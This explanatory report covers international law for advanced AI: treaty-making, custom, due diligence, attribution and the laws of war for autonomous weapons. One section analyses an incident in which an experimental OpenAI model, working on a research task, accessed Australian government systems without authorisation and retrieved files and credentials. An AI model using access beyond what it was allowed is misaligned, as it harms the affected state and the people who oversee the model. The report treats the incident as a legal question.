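# International rules for advanced AI: existing law, ways of adapting it, and coalitions of allied states

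## What is an international rule, and why does advanced AI strain the existing ones?

International law is the set of rules that states accept as binding in their dealings with one another. States make these rules by joining written agreements or by behaving over time in ways they come to regard as legally required, and they mostly have to enforce them on each other. Some of this law already limits what a state may do with artificial intelligence (AI), because rules on war and human rights apply whatever tools a state uses. Rules written specifically for AI are newer, and most are not binding. Governments disagree about whether that needs to change. Some want a binding treaty, some hold that existing law is enough, and some would begin with a small group of like-minded states.

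### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets rules for treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. The agreement's title matters little. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, a glossary from 1999, covers conventions, charters, protocols and exchanges of notes, all of which can be treaties if the states that made them meant to create legal rights and duties.

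Negotiators first draft a text and adopt it. Under the Vienna Convention, every state taking part must agree to the text by default, but an international conference can adopt it by a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority picks a different rule. Disarmament forums often require consensus, as the talks on autonomous weapons do, so one objection blocks a decision.

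Adopting a treaty settles its wording but does not bind any state. States then sign it. For some treaties, signing is enough to bind a state, but most large treaties also require the state to ratify, or formally declare its consent. The time between signing and ratifying lets a government win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty needs. During that time, the state must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not join. A state that never signed can usually accede later, which has the same effect as ratifying. A state that ratifies or accedes may attach a reservation, which excludes or alters particular provisions for that state, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would undercut the treaty's purpose.

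Even then the treaty may not be in force. Most treaties set their own condition for entry into force, commonly a fixed number of ratifications, and some also require that certain kinds of states be among those ratifying. If a treaty sets no condition, every negotiating state has to consent first. If an AI treaty required ratification by the countries where the leading developers are based, any one of them could keep it from entering into force. Without that requirement, it could enter into force but not bind the states whose conduct it was meant to change.

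Once in force, a treaty binds its parties, who must carry it out in good faith and cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for breaking it. Under the Vienna Convention, an outside state is bound by a treaty obligation only if it expressly accepts it in writing. States are legally equal, so a group of them has no more power to legislate for another state than a single state has. If a hundred states ratified a ban on some kind of AI but the United States and China did not, the ban would create no duty for either country. The hundred could still try to put economic pressure on states that stay out, for instance by refusing to sell to them.

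### Custom and soft law

One important way a treaty rule can bind states that never joined the treaty is by becoming customary international law. The standard reference is *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018), by the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for setting out and developing international law. *Draft conclusions* requires a general practice among states and acceptance of that practice as law, each shown by its own evidence. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not be old. It can include what governments say as well as what they do, and sometimes their inaction. Habit alone is not enough. For example, governments commonly roll out red carpets for visiting presidents, but this is not customary law because they don't consider it a legal duty.

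Custom binds states without each state's signature, but a state that openly and persistently objects while a rule is still forming is not bound by it for as long as it keeps objecting. (The commission leaves aside the few rules, known as peremptory norms, from which no state may depart.) A major AI power that disliked an emerging rule would therefore have good reason to object early.

Soft law is the name for written international commitments that are not legally binding, such as declarations and codes of conduct. The commission is now working on its own definition of a closely related category. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026) presented a provisional text covering written agreements between states or international organisations that "as such" create no rights or obligations under international law. A document's label is again a poor guide to whether it is binding.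 The United Nations Treaty Collection cites the 1992 Rio Declaration as a text that states did not intend to be binding, and the 1984 declaration by Britain and China on Hong Kong as a treaty.

Soft law is attractive because governments can agree to it without ratification or parliamentary approval. It can still have legal effects. Fife noted that some members of the International Law Commission thought non-binding agreements could count when lawyers interpret a treaty. A resolution can serve as evidence of customary law or help it develop, although the Commission is clear that no resolution creates custom by itself. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 began as a non-binding text, and parts of it may since have become customary law. Whether the same happens to a declaration on AI depends on what states do after the summit.

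Two looser terms, "norm" and "regime", are also common. A norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour among states, whether or not it is law. A regime is a set of rules on one subject and the bodies that administer them, such as the chemical weapons treaty and its inspectorate.

### Uses, technology and inputs

A rule must also specify what it regulates. In *International law and advanced AI*, Baker (2024) distinguished three things that binding controls could cover: what people do with AI, how developers build it, and the industrial inputs that go into it.

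Banning specific uses is the simplest approach. The European Union's AI Act largely works this way, setting tiers of control by risk and prohibiting the riskiest uses, such as social scoring. States could write a similar list into a treaty and add to it later, if they could agree on the additions. Such a list addresses deliberate misuse but does much less about accidents, because a system can malfunction or escape its operators' control while being used for something legal.

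Regulating the technology means placing duties on the development of AI systems, whatever they are for. Developers might have to protect a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) against theft, or pass agreed safety tests before release. A stricter regime could require a government to notify other states, or get their approval, before a large training run begins. Since small systems pose little danger, such rules need a threshold below which they do not apply, and someone has to keep updating it as the technology improves.

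Controlling inputs mostly means controlling chips. Developers also need data and algorithms, but Baker argued that computing power is the easiest input for states to control, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and track and that suppliers can withhold. A handful of firms and countries dominate chip production. Chip controls would not work alone, and would probably also require limits on the spread of finished models and chip-making know-how.

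The three approaches trade precision against ease of checking. A ban on a use addresses the harm directly, but inspectors would have to find out what someone did with a piece of software. A limit on chips is far easier to check but much less precise, since the same hardware can train a model for drug discovery or one for military targeting.

### Frontier models, AGI and superintelligence

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. The definition is relative, so a model can drop out of the category without changing. Governments that want to apply the definition have to set a threshold, which may not be public, and other governments would struggle to copy a secret one. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up a framework to vet the national security risks of the most advanced systems, as O'Brien (2026) reported for the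 Associated Press. The order provides for secret benchmarking, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* gives the usual order: today's narrower systems, then AGI, then superintelligence as a theoretical last stage. No treaty defines AGI, and there is no agreed test that an inspector could run for either AGI or superintelligence.

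In US government documents, "Super Intelligence" may now mean any artificial intelligence. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The full text, published in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same scope that US law already gives to artificial intelligence. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people set, which includes much ordinary software. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition, so the official meaning may change again.

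*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found both "superintelligence" and "AI" in use across departments. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, its initiative on the AI supply chain, describes the project as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times further down. California has ordered its own agencies to keep using "AI". The inconsistency matters for diplomacy because, under the Vienna Convention, lawyers read treaty terms in their ordinary meaning unless the parties intended a special one, and "superintelligence" now has two very different meanings. A treaty that used the word without defining it would make a dispute likely.

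### Where advanced AI strains rule-making

One difficulty with international rules for advanced AI is that the people who negotiate them mostly do not run the systems. As Baker pointed out, the most powerful models come almost entirely from corporate laboratories, which train them on commercial chips in commercial data centres. Treaties bind states, so a treaty on AI would have to oblige each government to regulate its own companies, or else place duties on companies directly, which is less common in international law and would still leave enforcement mostly to governments. Customary law has a similar gap, because the International Law Commission does not count the conduct of private actors as practice that forms custom. Even if every leading laboratory followed the same safety procedure for years, no legal rule would follow from that alone. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global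 Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that firms and civil society groups take part in the many forums on AI, but that states still decide the agenda, the negotiation and the implementation.

The same model can also serve both civilian and military purposes. Natorski classes AI with the steam engine, electricity and computers as a general-purpose technology, one whose uses spread through the whole economy. A model that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair its systems or help an army break into someone else's. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, credits the AI industry for American leadership and in the next paragraph raises the national security questions that advanced capabilities bring. International forums tend to discuss weapons in one set of talks and human rights or trade in another. A rule made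 in one set of talks can therefore stop applying to a model when its owner switches it from civilian to military use, or the reverse.

Advanced AI is also harder to count than the weapons arms control was designed for, such as missiles, which inspectors can find and photograph. Model weights are a file that someone can copy without the original going missing, and examining the file does not reveal everything the model can do. This is the main reason so many proposals focus on chips instead. Secrecy makes verification (the means by which parties check each other's compliance) even harder, and it also affects customary law. Under the commission's conclusions, a state's silence can count as acceptance of a practice only if that state was in a position to react, so its silence about a training run it has not heard of does not count.

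The last strain is that international rules are slow to make. By Baker's account, it took more than ten years to get from the first UN discussions of international supervision of nuclear material to a negotiated statute for the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Vienna Convention dates from 1969 but did not enter into force until 1980. The International Law Commission worked from 2012 to 2018 on a project that only set out how to identify custom.

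AI development can move faster than treaty procedures. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* introduced a reasoning test on which people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard version, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). By comparison, the Vienna Convention requires a state to give twelve months' notice before leaving a treaty that allows withdrawal but has no exit clause.

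AI progress may be speeding up. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The estimate covers only one company and the kind of task on which progress is easiest to measure, so it should not be generalized to all intellectual work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. An international inspector would face the same objection from rival governments.

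### The main bodies of law and forums

In mid-2025, Natorski cited a UN advisory body's reference to hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles on AI, and noted that only a few states take part continuously in the most significant ones. The table lists those most relevant to the rest of this report, along with some older regimes that serve as models.

| Body of law or forum | Subject | Does it bind, and whom? |
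|---|---|---|
| Customary international law | General duties of states | Yes: all states, except persistent objectors |
| United Nations Charter | Use of force, peace and security | Yes: all UN members |
| International humanitarian law | Conduct of armed conflict | Yes: treaty rules bind their parties, customary rules bind more widely |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Particular weapons; host of the autonomous weapons talks | Yes: states that join, and each protocol only those that accept it |
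| UN General Assembly resolutions on AI | Civilian and military AI | No |
| REAIM summits (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) | Military AI | No |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Human rights, democracy, rule of law | Yes: states that ratify, once it is in force |
| EU AI Act | AI on the European market | Yes, as EU law: member states and companies active there |
| OECD AI recommendation; G7 Hiroshima Process | Principles for civilian AI | No |
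| AI summits, from 2023 | Safety of advanced AI, later wider themes | No |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty; Chemical Weapons Convention | Models for an AI treaty | Yes: their parties |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Export controls on arms and dual-use goods | No: members apply it through their own laws |

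## Which general rules of international law already apply to AI?

The rules that bind the most states, such as the UN Charter and customary law, are older than modern AI and do not mention it. Most international lawyers think they cover AI anyway, a position known as technology neutrality. Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty* therefore argues that governments should work out what existing law requires of them before negotiating a new treaty, since negotiations are slow and a compromise text could weaken standards that already apply.

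### Technology neutrality and where it runs out

Lawyers often base the argument that existing law covers AI on a 1996 advisory opinion about nuclear weapons from the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court. States signed the UN Charter in June 1945, three weeks before the first atomic bomb test, so few delegates can have had nuclear weapons in mind. The Court still held that the Charter's rules on force apply "regardless of the weapons employed", and that the laws of war cover future weapons as well as past ones. By the same logic, both sets of rules cover AI.

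The other support is evolutionary interpretation, which means reading an old treaty term in its present-day sense. In 2009 the Court interpreted the word "commerce" in an 1858 treaty that let Costa Rica use a river belonging to Nicaragua. Nicaragua argued that the word covered only trade in goods, but the Court held that it also covered carrying tourists, because states that put a general term into a treaty meant to last indefinitely must expect its meaning to change. A lawyer could similarly argue that a treaty protecting "correspondence" protects messages from being read by an AI system.

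In the nuclear opinion, the judges found that the law applied but could not say whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in self-defence when its survival was at stake. They split seven to seven on the paragraph saying so, which passed on the president's casting vote. States could likewise agree that a rule applies to AI and still disagree about what it requires. Interpreting existing law, including the Charter, also cannot create an inspectorate, a threshold for large training runs or a deadline for reporting accidents.

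Cyber operations are the closest test of how far existing law can be interpreted to cover new technology. Just Security describes significant progress, citing published national positions and the *Tallinn Manuals*, in which groups of experts set out how existing law applies. But governments still disagree about some of the most basic rules, including whether breaking into another state's computers is unlawful in itself.

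### Force, intervention and sovereignty

The UN Charter bans the threat or use of force against another state. Many governments decide whether a cyber operation amounts to force by comparing its scale and effects with those of a conventional attack. The ban would cover a state that used an AI agent to open a dam and flood a town, while using one to copy files would fall well short of force. A state that suffers an armed attack, the gravest form of force, may defend itself, but targeting law limits how it fights.

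The rule against intervention covers some kinds of pressure short of force. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), a case about US support for rebels, the ICJ held that intervention is unlawful when it uses coercion on matters a state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system. Just Security gives the examples of using AI to influence elections or run malicious cyber operations against critical sectors. Changing the vote count would almost certainly count as coercion, but it is much less clear that flooding a country with persuasive AI-written posts would, since voters remain free to ignore them.

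Sovereignty is even more contested. France said in 2019 that another state's unauthorised entry into French systems can breach its sovereignty. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that he saw no specific rule against such cyber operations beyond the ban on intervention. Brian Egan, then the US State Department's legal adviser, said in 2016 that remote operations on computers in another country do not automatically violate international law. AI agents that can break into systems cheaply will make this disagreement matter more.

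### Harm that starts on a state's territory

The rules discussed so far limit what states themselves do. Since companies build most of the leading models, due diligence may matter more. This is a state's duty to take reasonable measures to prevent activities on its territory from seriously harming other states. A state that takes reasonable care meets this duty even if harm follows.

The *Trail Smelter* arbitration between the United States and Canada, which ended in 1941, concerned a privately owned smelter in British Columbia whose fumes damaged land in Washington State. The tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It awarded compensation and ordered limits on the smelter's future emissions. The tribunal could order these remedies only because Canada had agreed to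 the arbitration.

In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the ICJ applied a similar idea in a case that did not involve pollution. Mines in Albanian waters had killed more than 40 British sailors. The Court never established who laid them, but it concluded that Albania must have known they were there and should have warned passing ships. It held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights, and the knowledge requirement is the important part of this rule for AI.

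Later rulings set stricter duties for governments. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a case about factories on a river between Argentina and Uruguay, the Court held that due diligence means adopting suitable rules and enforcing them on public and private operators. It added that general international law can require an environmental impact assessment before a risky industrial project goes ahead. The Court found that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties under the two countries' river treaty by failing to inform Argentina, but it did not find that Uruguay had polluted the river. Argentina received a declaration of the breach, and the mill that had opened kept running.

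The Court's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change went further. It described the duty to prevent significant harm to the climate as stringent and said that a state may be responsible for failing to regulate emissions by private companies. The wrong is the state's own failure to regulate, so nobody has to show that the companies acted on its behalf. This reasoning is also relevant to states that fail to regulate dangerous AI development by private companies.

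The main question is whether due diligence duties developed in environmental law can legitimately be applied to AI. Supporters can point out that *Corfu Channel* had nothing to do with the environment. Sceptics can answer that the more demanding duties, such as impact assessment, grew out of decades of environmental practice that has no equivalent in computing. Governments also disagree. Australia said in 2017 that a state which knows of a wrongful cyber act from its territory, and is able to stop it, should take reasonable steps to do so. The United States said in a 2021 submission to a UN expert group that it had not found the state practice and legal conviction needed to make due diligence a general obligation. The narrow duty not to tolerate known harm looks fairly secure for AI, but the case for a duty to assess models in advance rests, for now, on analogy.

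### Human rights treaties

Human rights law protects people from governments, including their own. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) protects the rights to life, privacy, free expression and a fair trial, and forbids discrimination. A government that uses AI to watch protesters or to help decide who gets bail has the same duties as it would if officials did the work. It must also take reasonable steps to protect people from abuse by private companies.

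Not all states have accepted all the main human rights instruments, though Just Security describes them as agreed by all states. China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, have each ratified only one of the two covenants. China has ratified the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, but it has not ratified the one on civil and political rights, which it signed in 1998. The United States has ratified only the civil and political covenant, and reads it as covering only people on US territory. The UN committee of experts that monitors the treaty rejects that reading. On the US view, a person abroad harmed by an American government system would have no claim under the covenant.

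Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), but these principles are not legally binding. An individual can enforce a human right against an AI developer only where national law requires companies to respect that right.

### The purpose test for biological and chemical weapons

Two disarmament treaties already cover some of the worst uses of AI without listing specific technologies. The Biological Weapons Convention (1972) bans developing, producing or keeping biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, "whatever their origin or method of production". The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) similarly treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Chlorine, for example, is lawful for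 treating water but not for filling shells.

Because the test depends on purpose, it does not matter whether a chemist or an AI model designed the molecule. The chemical treaty's lists of substances mostly determine what companies must declare and what inspectors check, so a new nerve agent can be illegal before it is added to a list, which is a separate and slower process. Both treaties also require states to prohibit people within their territory from carrying out the banned activities.

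The test works less well for the model itself. A model that could help someone design a pathogen is not a biological agent, and a company that trains it for medical research has a peaceful purpose. The conventions would prohibit a state from using the model to make a weapon or knowingly helping another state to do so. They do not set a level of biological skill above which a developer must withhold a model, and they let each government decide how to prevent weapons work on its territory. Purpose is hard to judge even in a laboratory, and it mostly goes unchecked because the biological convention has no inspection body.

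### When does an act count as the act of a state?

For most of these rules, a state is responsible only if the conduct was its own, a test lawyers call attribution. The usual statement of the test is in the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, under which a state is responsible when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts rely on them heavily.

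Anything a state organ does in its official capacity counts as an act of the state, even if an official exceeds instructions. State organs include ministries, armed forces, police, courts, and regional and local authorities. The articles do not mention AI agents, but lawyers would probably treat an agent as a tool of whoever runs it. A defence ministry could not escape responsibility by saying that nobody asked its agent to do what it did, although some rules require intent and might not apply to a real accident.

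Even if no state organ was involved, a private company's conduct counts as the state's when the law gives the company governmental powers and it is using them. Private prison guards are a standard example. A firm authorized by statute to decide visa applications with an AI system might be another, but only for those decisions.

A state is also responsible for private conduct that it instructed, directed or controlled. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ held that the United States was not responsible for all the acts of the rebels it had funded, trained and equipped, because responsibility required effective control of the particular operations. In 1999 a UN criminal tribunal accepted a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, but in 2007 the ICJ declined to use that test for state responsibility. Buying a laboratory's models, or even paying for their development, would therefore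 not normally make a government responsible for what the laboratory does with them.

Finally, a state can become responsible for other people's conduct by adopting it afterwards. The ICJ did not treat the initial attack by Iranian students on the US embassy in Tehran in 1979 as Iran's act, but it held that the occupation became Iran's act when the country's leaders endorsed it and decided to keep the hostages. The state has to accept the conduct as its own, not just express approval.

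### An example: the Australian health portal

In June 2026, OpenAI's models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. The company admits this in its apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The most serious case involved a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model was experimental, was not intended for release, and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Its task was to research spending on medicines for skin conditions. It retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records.

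Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to show how slowly Australia learned of this. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company did not notify the agency that runs the portal until 10 September, when it emailed an address for tip-offs from the public. In that email, OpenAI reported no evidence of access to credentials, which does not match its later account. The prime minister's office did not hear of the incident for another nine days.

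On the public facts, the United States is almost certainly not responsible for the breach itself. OpenAI is not a state organ, and training a commercial model is not a governmental power that US law has delegated to it. No public evidence suggests that US officials instructed the model's operators or controlled the run, and the US government has not adopted the breach as its own. Vetting a company's models for security risks, as the White House's June order provides, would not make the United States responsible, because regulating a company is different from directing its operations.

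Even if a US agency had run the same agent, Australia's case would be uncertain. The breach caused no damage on the scale of an armed attack. It did not coerce Australia into any decision, so the rule against intervention would probably not apply either. Australia would have to argue that the breach violated its sovereignty. It could cite the French view that unauthorised entry is enough, and the United States could reply with Egan's position that it is not.

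A due diligence claim would not need to attribute the breach to the US government, because the wrong would be the government's own failure to act. Under Australia's 2017 test, the claim looks weak, since nothing public shows that Washington knew of the breach while it could still have stopped it. Under the stricter standard in environmental cases, the question would be what a careful government should have foreseen. Such a government might have required companies to keep experimental agents away from live outside systems, review what their agents had done, and report intrusions within days. It might also have set up a way to warn the affected country.

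Australia would then have to show serious harm. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's own statement would weaken that claim, because he called the direct implications minor, as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported in November. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described the breach as one of several recent ones by rogue AI agents around the world. No government can now call the risk unforeseeable, so a second incident would be harder to excuse.

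**What remedy does Australia have?** If the United States had broken an obligation, Australia could demand that it stop, give assurances and make reparation. Australia could also take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that a state may use, within limits, to press a wrongdoing state to comply. These remedies are not available against a state that has not committed a wrong. Australia would also find it difficult to get a ruling, because the United States withdrew its general consent to the ICJ's jurisdiction in the 1980s. The United States can also veto any action by the UN Security Council. The two governments could agree to arbitrate, as the United States and Canada did over the smelter, but the United States would have little reason to.

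That leaves diplomacy and national law. Albanese took his complaint to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Australia could also consider suing the company in US courts, where the obvious statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The act requires proof of intent. Law firms cited in Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) say no court has decided how to establish intent when an AI program causes the intrusion. In August a US appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win a claim under the act against Perplexity over its AI agents, but those agents were working for human users.

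Australian police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened a criminal investigation. The government is instead planning new laws. Information Age reported that it accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, including that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence for developers who do not take reasonable steps to stop a model's harmful conduct. Such an offence could avoid the need to prove what a model intended. The government also plans an AI safety regulator that can impose penalties. These measures look more useful to Australia than anything it could get from international law, although they depend on OpenAI caring about access to the Australian market.

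### What the general rules leave out

No general rule of international law requires a state to license AI developers or to have models tested. One government might decide that due diligence requires these measures, but another could do much less and argue, with some justification, that no court has ruled that it must do more.

Companies and governments also have no general duty to report AI incidents to affected countries. After the Chernobyl disaster, states agreed a convention in 1986 on early notification of nuclear accidents that could harm other countries. No comparable global treaty exists for AI, though Baker suggested a mandatory warning system for AI security incidents. *Corfu Channel* supports a duty to warn of a known danger, but a government can hardly warn others of a danger that a company has not reported to it. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí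 po průniku agenta OpenAI* noted that companies currently decide whether to disclose breaches like the Australian one. Both OpenAI and Anthropic, however, told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a reporting law.

Australia has not yet closed this gap. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* stated that immediate reporting would become mandatory, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reported that the published review only asks officials to consider reporting requirements. The government expects to bring its AI legislation to parliament in 2027.

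General international law also does little to govern what companies do with models internally. A rule that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered the Australian breach, because OpenAI never meant to release the model involved. Other governments may not know that an internal model exists, in which case they cannot object to it or ask its home state to act.

Most of these rules also take effect only after something has gone wrong. Under the Commission's articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event happens. That is tolerable for fumes, which a tribunal can measure and then limit, but a poor fit for an AI accident that nobody could reverse. Procedural duties are the main exception. In 2015 the ICJ found that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road along a river without first assessing the environmental risk, even though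 Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. A similar duty to assess large training runs would give other states a legal basis for complaint before an accident, but the Court has so far recognised the duty only for environmental risks.

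## How do the laws of war apply to military AI?

Unlike most of the general rules, international humanitarian law (the laws of war) sets out what armed forces must do before they attack. The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I (1977), a treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions and has more than 170 parties, including China, Russia, Britain and France. The United States, Israel, Iran and India have not ratified it, but most of its rules on attacks still bind them as customary law.

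The rules affect two kinds of military AI differently. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An example is a drone that patrols an area and dives at anything it classifies as a tank. Decision-support software only recommends targets, and a person decides whether to strike. It might, for example, rank buildings by how likely they are to be command posts.

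### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52 of the Protocol, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A tank nearly always qualifies, and a school qualifies while soldiers are firing from its roof but normally not after they leave. When in doubt, attackers must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a school or house is not in military use. Article 51 also bans indiscriminate attacks, including those with weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective.

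A commander who launches an autonomous weapon needs good grounds to expect that it will strike only lawful targets where and when it is used. This is hardest when the targets are people, because a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target. With decision-support software, the person who approves the strike needs good reason to believe that the target is military. The software's score is evidence for that, but the person may be unable to judge how strong it is.

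Proportionality forbids an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. No formula exists for this comparison, and lawyers usually ask what a reasonable commander would have decided with the same information. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but the target's military value depends on the war plan and can change within hours. An autonomous weapon acts on a judgement its commander made earlier. If the commander accepted the risk to two farm workers near a missile launcher at dawn, that judgement does not cover a strike at noon, when a crowd has gathered there.

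Article 57 requires attackers to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. They must also warn civilians when circumstances permit. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. An autonomous attack can be called off only if a person can watch and recall the weapon or the weapon can detect the problem itself. A drone that has lost its radio link has to detect the problem itself. When decision-support software makes a recommendation, someone has to check the evidence behind it and needs enough time to do so. Software can also make more precautions feasible. If a program can find last week's satellite image in seconds, it is hard to argue that looking at the image was not feasible.

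### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the results.

Reviewers of an autonomous weapon need evidence of how its software behaves as well as the usual data on blast and range. It is less clear whether targeting software needs a review at all. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The wording of Article 36 partly supports this, since "means or method of warfare" is broader than "weapon".

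A one-time review suits an artillery shell because the next batch will behave like the first, but retraining a model can change its behaviour in ways its developers did not intend. For example, a model that gets better at recognising military lorries in snow might get worse at telling them apart from ambulances. Even an unchanged model can become unreliable when an army moves it to a country where civilian vehicles look different. If a system keeps learning while in use, nobody has reviewed the version that attacks. Article 36 does not specify how much change makes a weapon new. To limit new errors, a cautious state could freeze the model between reviews and repeat a fixed set of tests after every update, but this would also delay corrections.

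Armed forces are under pressure to review weapons faster. In September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that legal reviews of counter-drone weapons take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo also bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. That rule is reasonable for hardware, but finding out whether retraining changed a model materially can require new testing.

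### The Martens clause and command responsibility

Under the Martens clause, which dates from 1899, people in situations that no treaty addresses are still protected by custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. On a narrow reading, this means only that the lack of a treaty ban does not make a weapon lawful. On a broad reading, public conscience can itself make a weapon unlawful, and campaigners use this reading to argue against machines that kill without a human decision. No court has outlawed a weapon on the basis of the clause alone. The clause adds little for decision-support software, because the ordinary rules already cover the person who approves the strike.

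Under the rule of command responsibility in Articles 86 and 87, commanders are responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew about it, or should have known from the information they had, and did not take feasible steps to prevent or punish it. A commander who learns that staff are approving software recommendations without checking them, and lets this continue, could be responsible for unlawful strikes that follow. The rule fits autonomous weapons less well because a machine is not a subordinate who can commit a crime. Prosecutors would have to examine how the commander and others chose, tested and launched the weapon.

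| Rule | Articles of the Protocol | Does it bind states outside the Protocol, such as the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 48, 51, 52 | Yes, as custom |
| Proportionality | 51, 57 | Yes, as custom |
| Precautions | 57 | Yes, as custom, though some details are in dispute |
| Weapon review | 36 | Disputed; the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy |
| Martens clause | 1 | Yes, as custom and through older treaties, but its effect is in dispute |
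| Command responsibility | 86, 87 | Yes, as custom, though courts have differed on what a commander must have known |

States that agree on a principle can still disagree about its details. For example, the Pentagon's law of war manual long denied that customary international law requires attackers to presume civilian status in cases of doubt, and moved closer to that presumption only in a 2023 revision.

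### Why laboratory accuracy does not settle distinction

Suppose an army tests a vehicle recogniser and finds that it detects 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. The army then uses it to scan 10,000 vehicles in a region where 1% of vehicles are military. It flags 95 of the 100 military vehicles and 198 of the 9,900 civilian ones. Only about 32% of the flagged vehicles are military, so a weapon that attacked everything it flagged would hit about two civilian vehicles for every military one.

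The result is this poor because military vehicles are so rare in the region. If half of the 10,000 vehicles were military, as they might be near a front line, the same recogniser would flag 4,750 military vehicles and 100 civilian ones, and about 98% of its flags would be correct. For 95% of its flags to be correct in the original region, it could wrongly flag only about 5 of the 9,900 civilian vehicles, an error rate of 0.05%, which is one-fortieth of its rate in testing.

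How much human review helps depends on how careful the reviewers are. If they keep all 95 military vehicles on the list and catch 90% of the mistakes, about 20 civilian vehicles remain. If they are rushed and catch only half, 99 civilian vehicles remain, more than the number of military ones. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that real operations push reviewers towards rubber-stamping, because they have little time to decide and people tend to trust a machine's output too readily.

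Even a much higher accuracy figure would not show that a particular attack is lawful. Test images may be a poor guide to battlefields, which have smoke, damaged vehicles and decoys. An attack's legality also depends on facts that an image may not show, such as whether the crew of a correctly identified tank is surrendering or whether the tank is parked beside a full hospital. If a model mistakes a type of bus for a troop carrier, it will repeat the error wherever the army uses it, whereas a soldier who does so makes a single mistake. The law sets no minimum accuracy, and the duty to verify applies to each attack.

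### US Directive 3000.09

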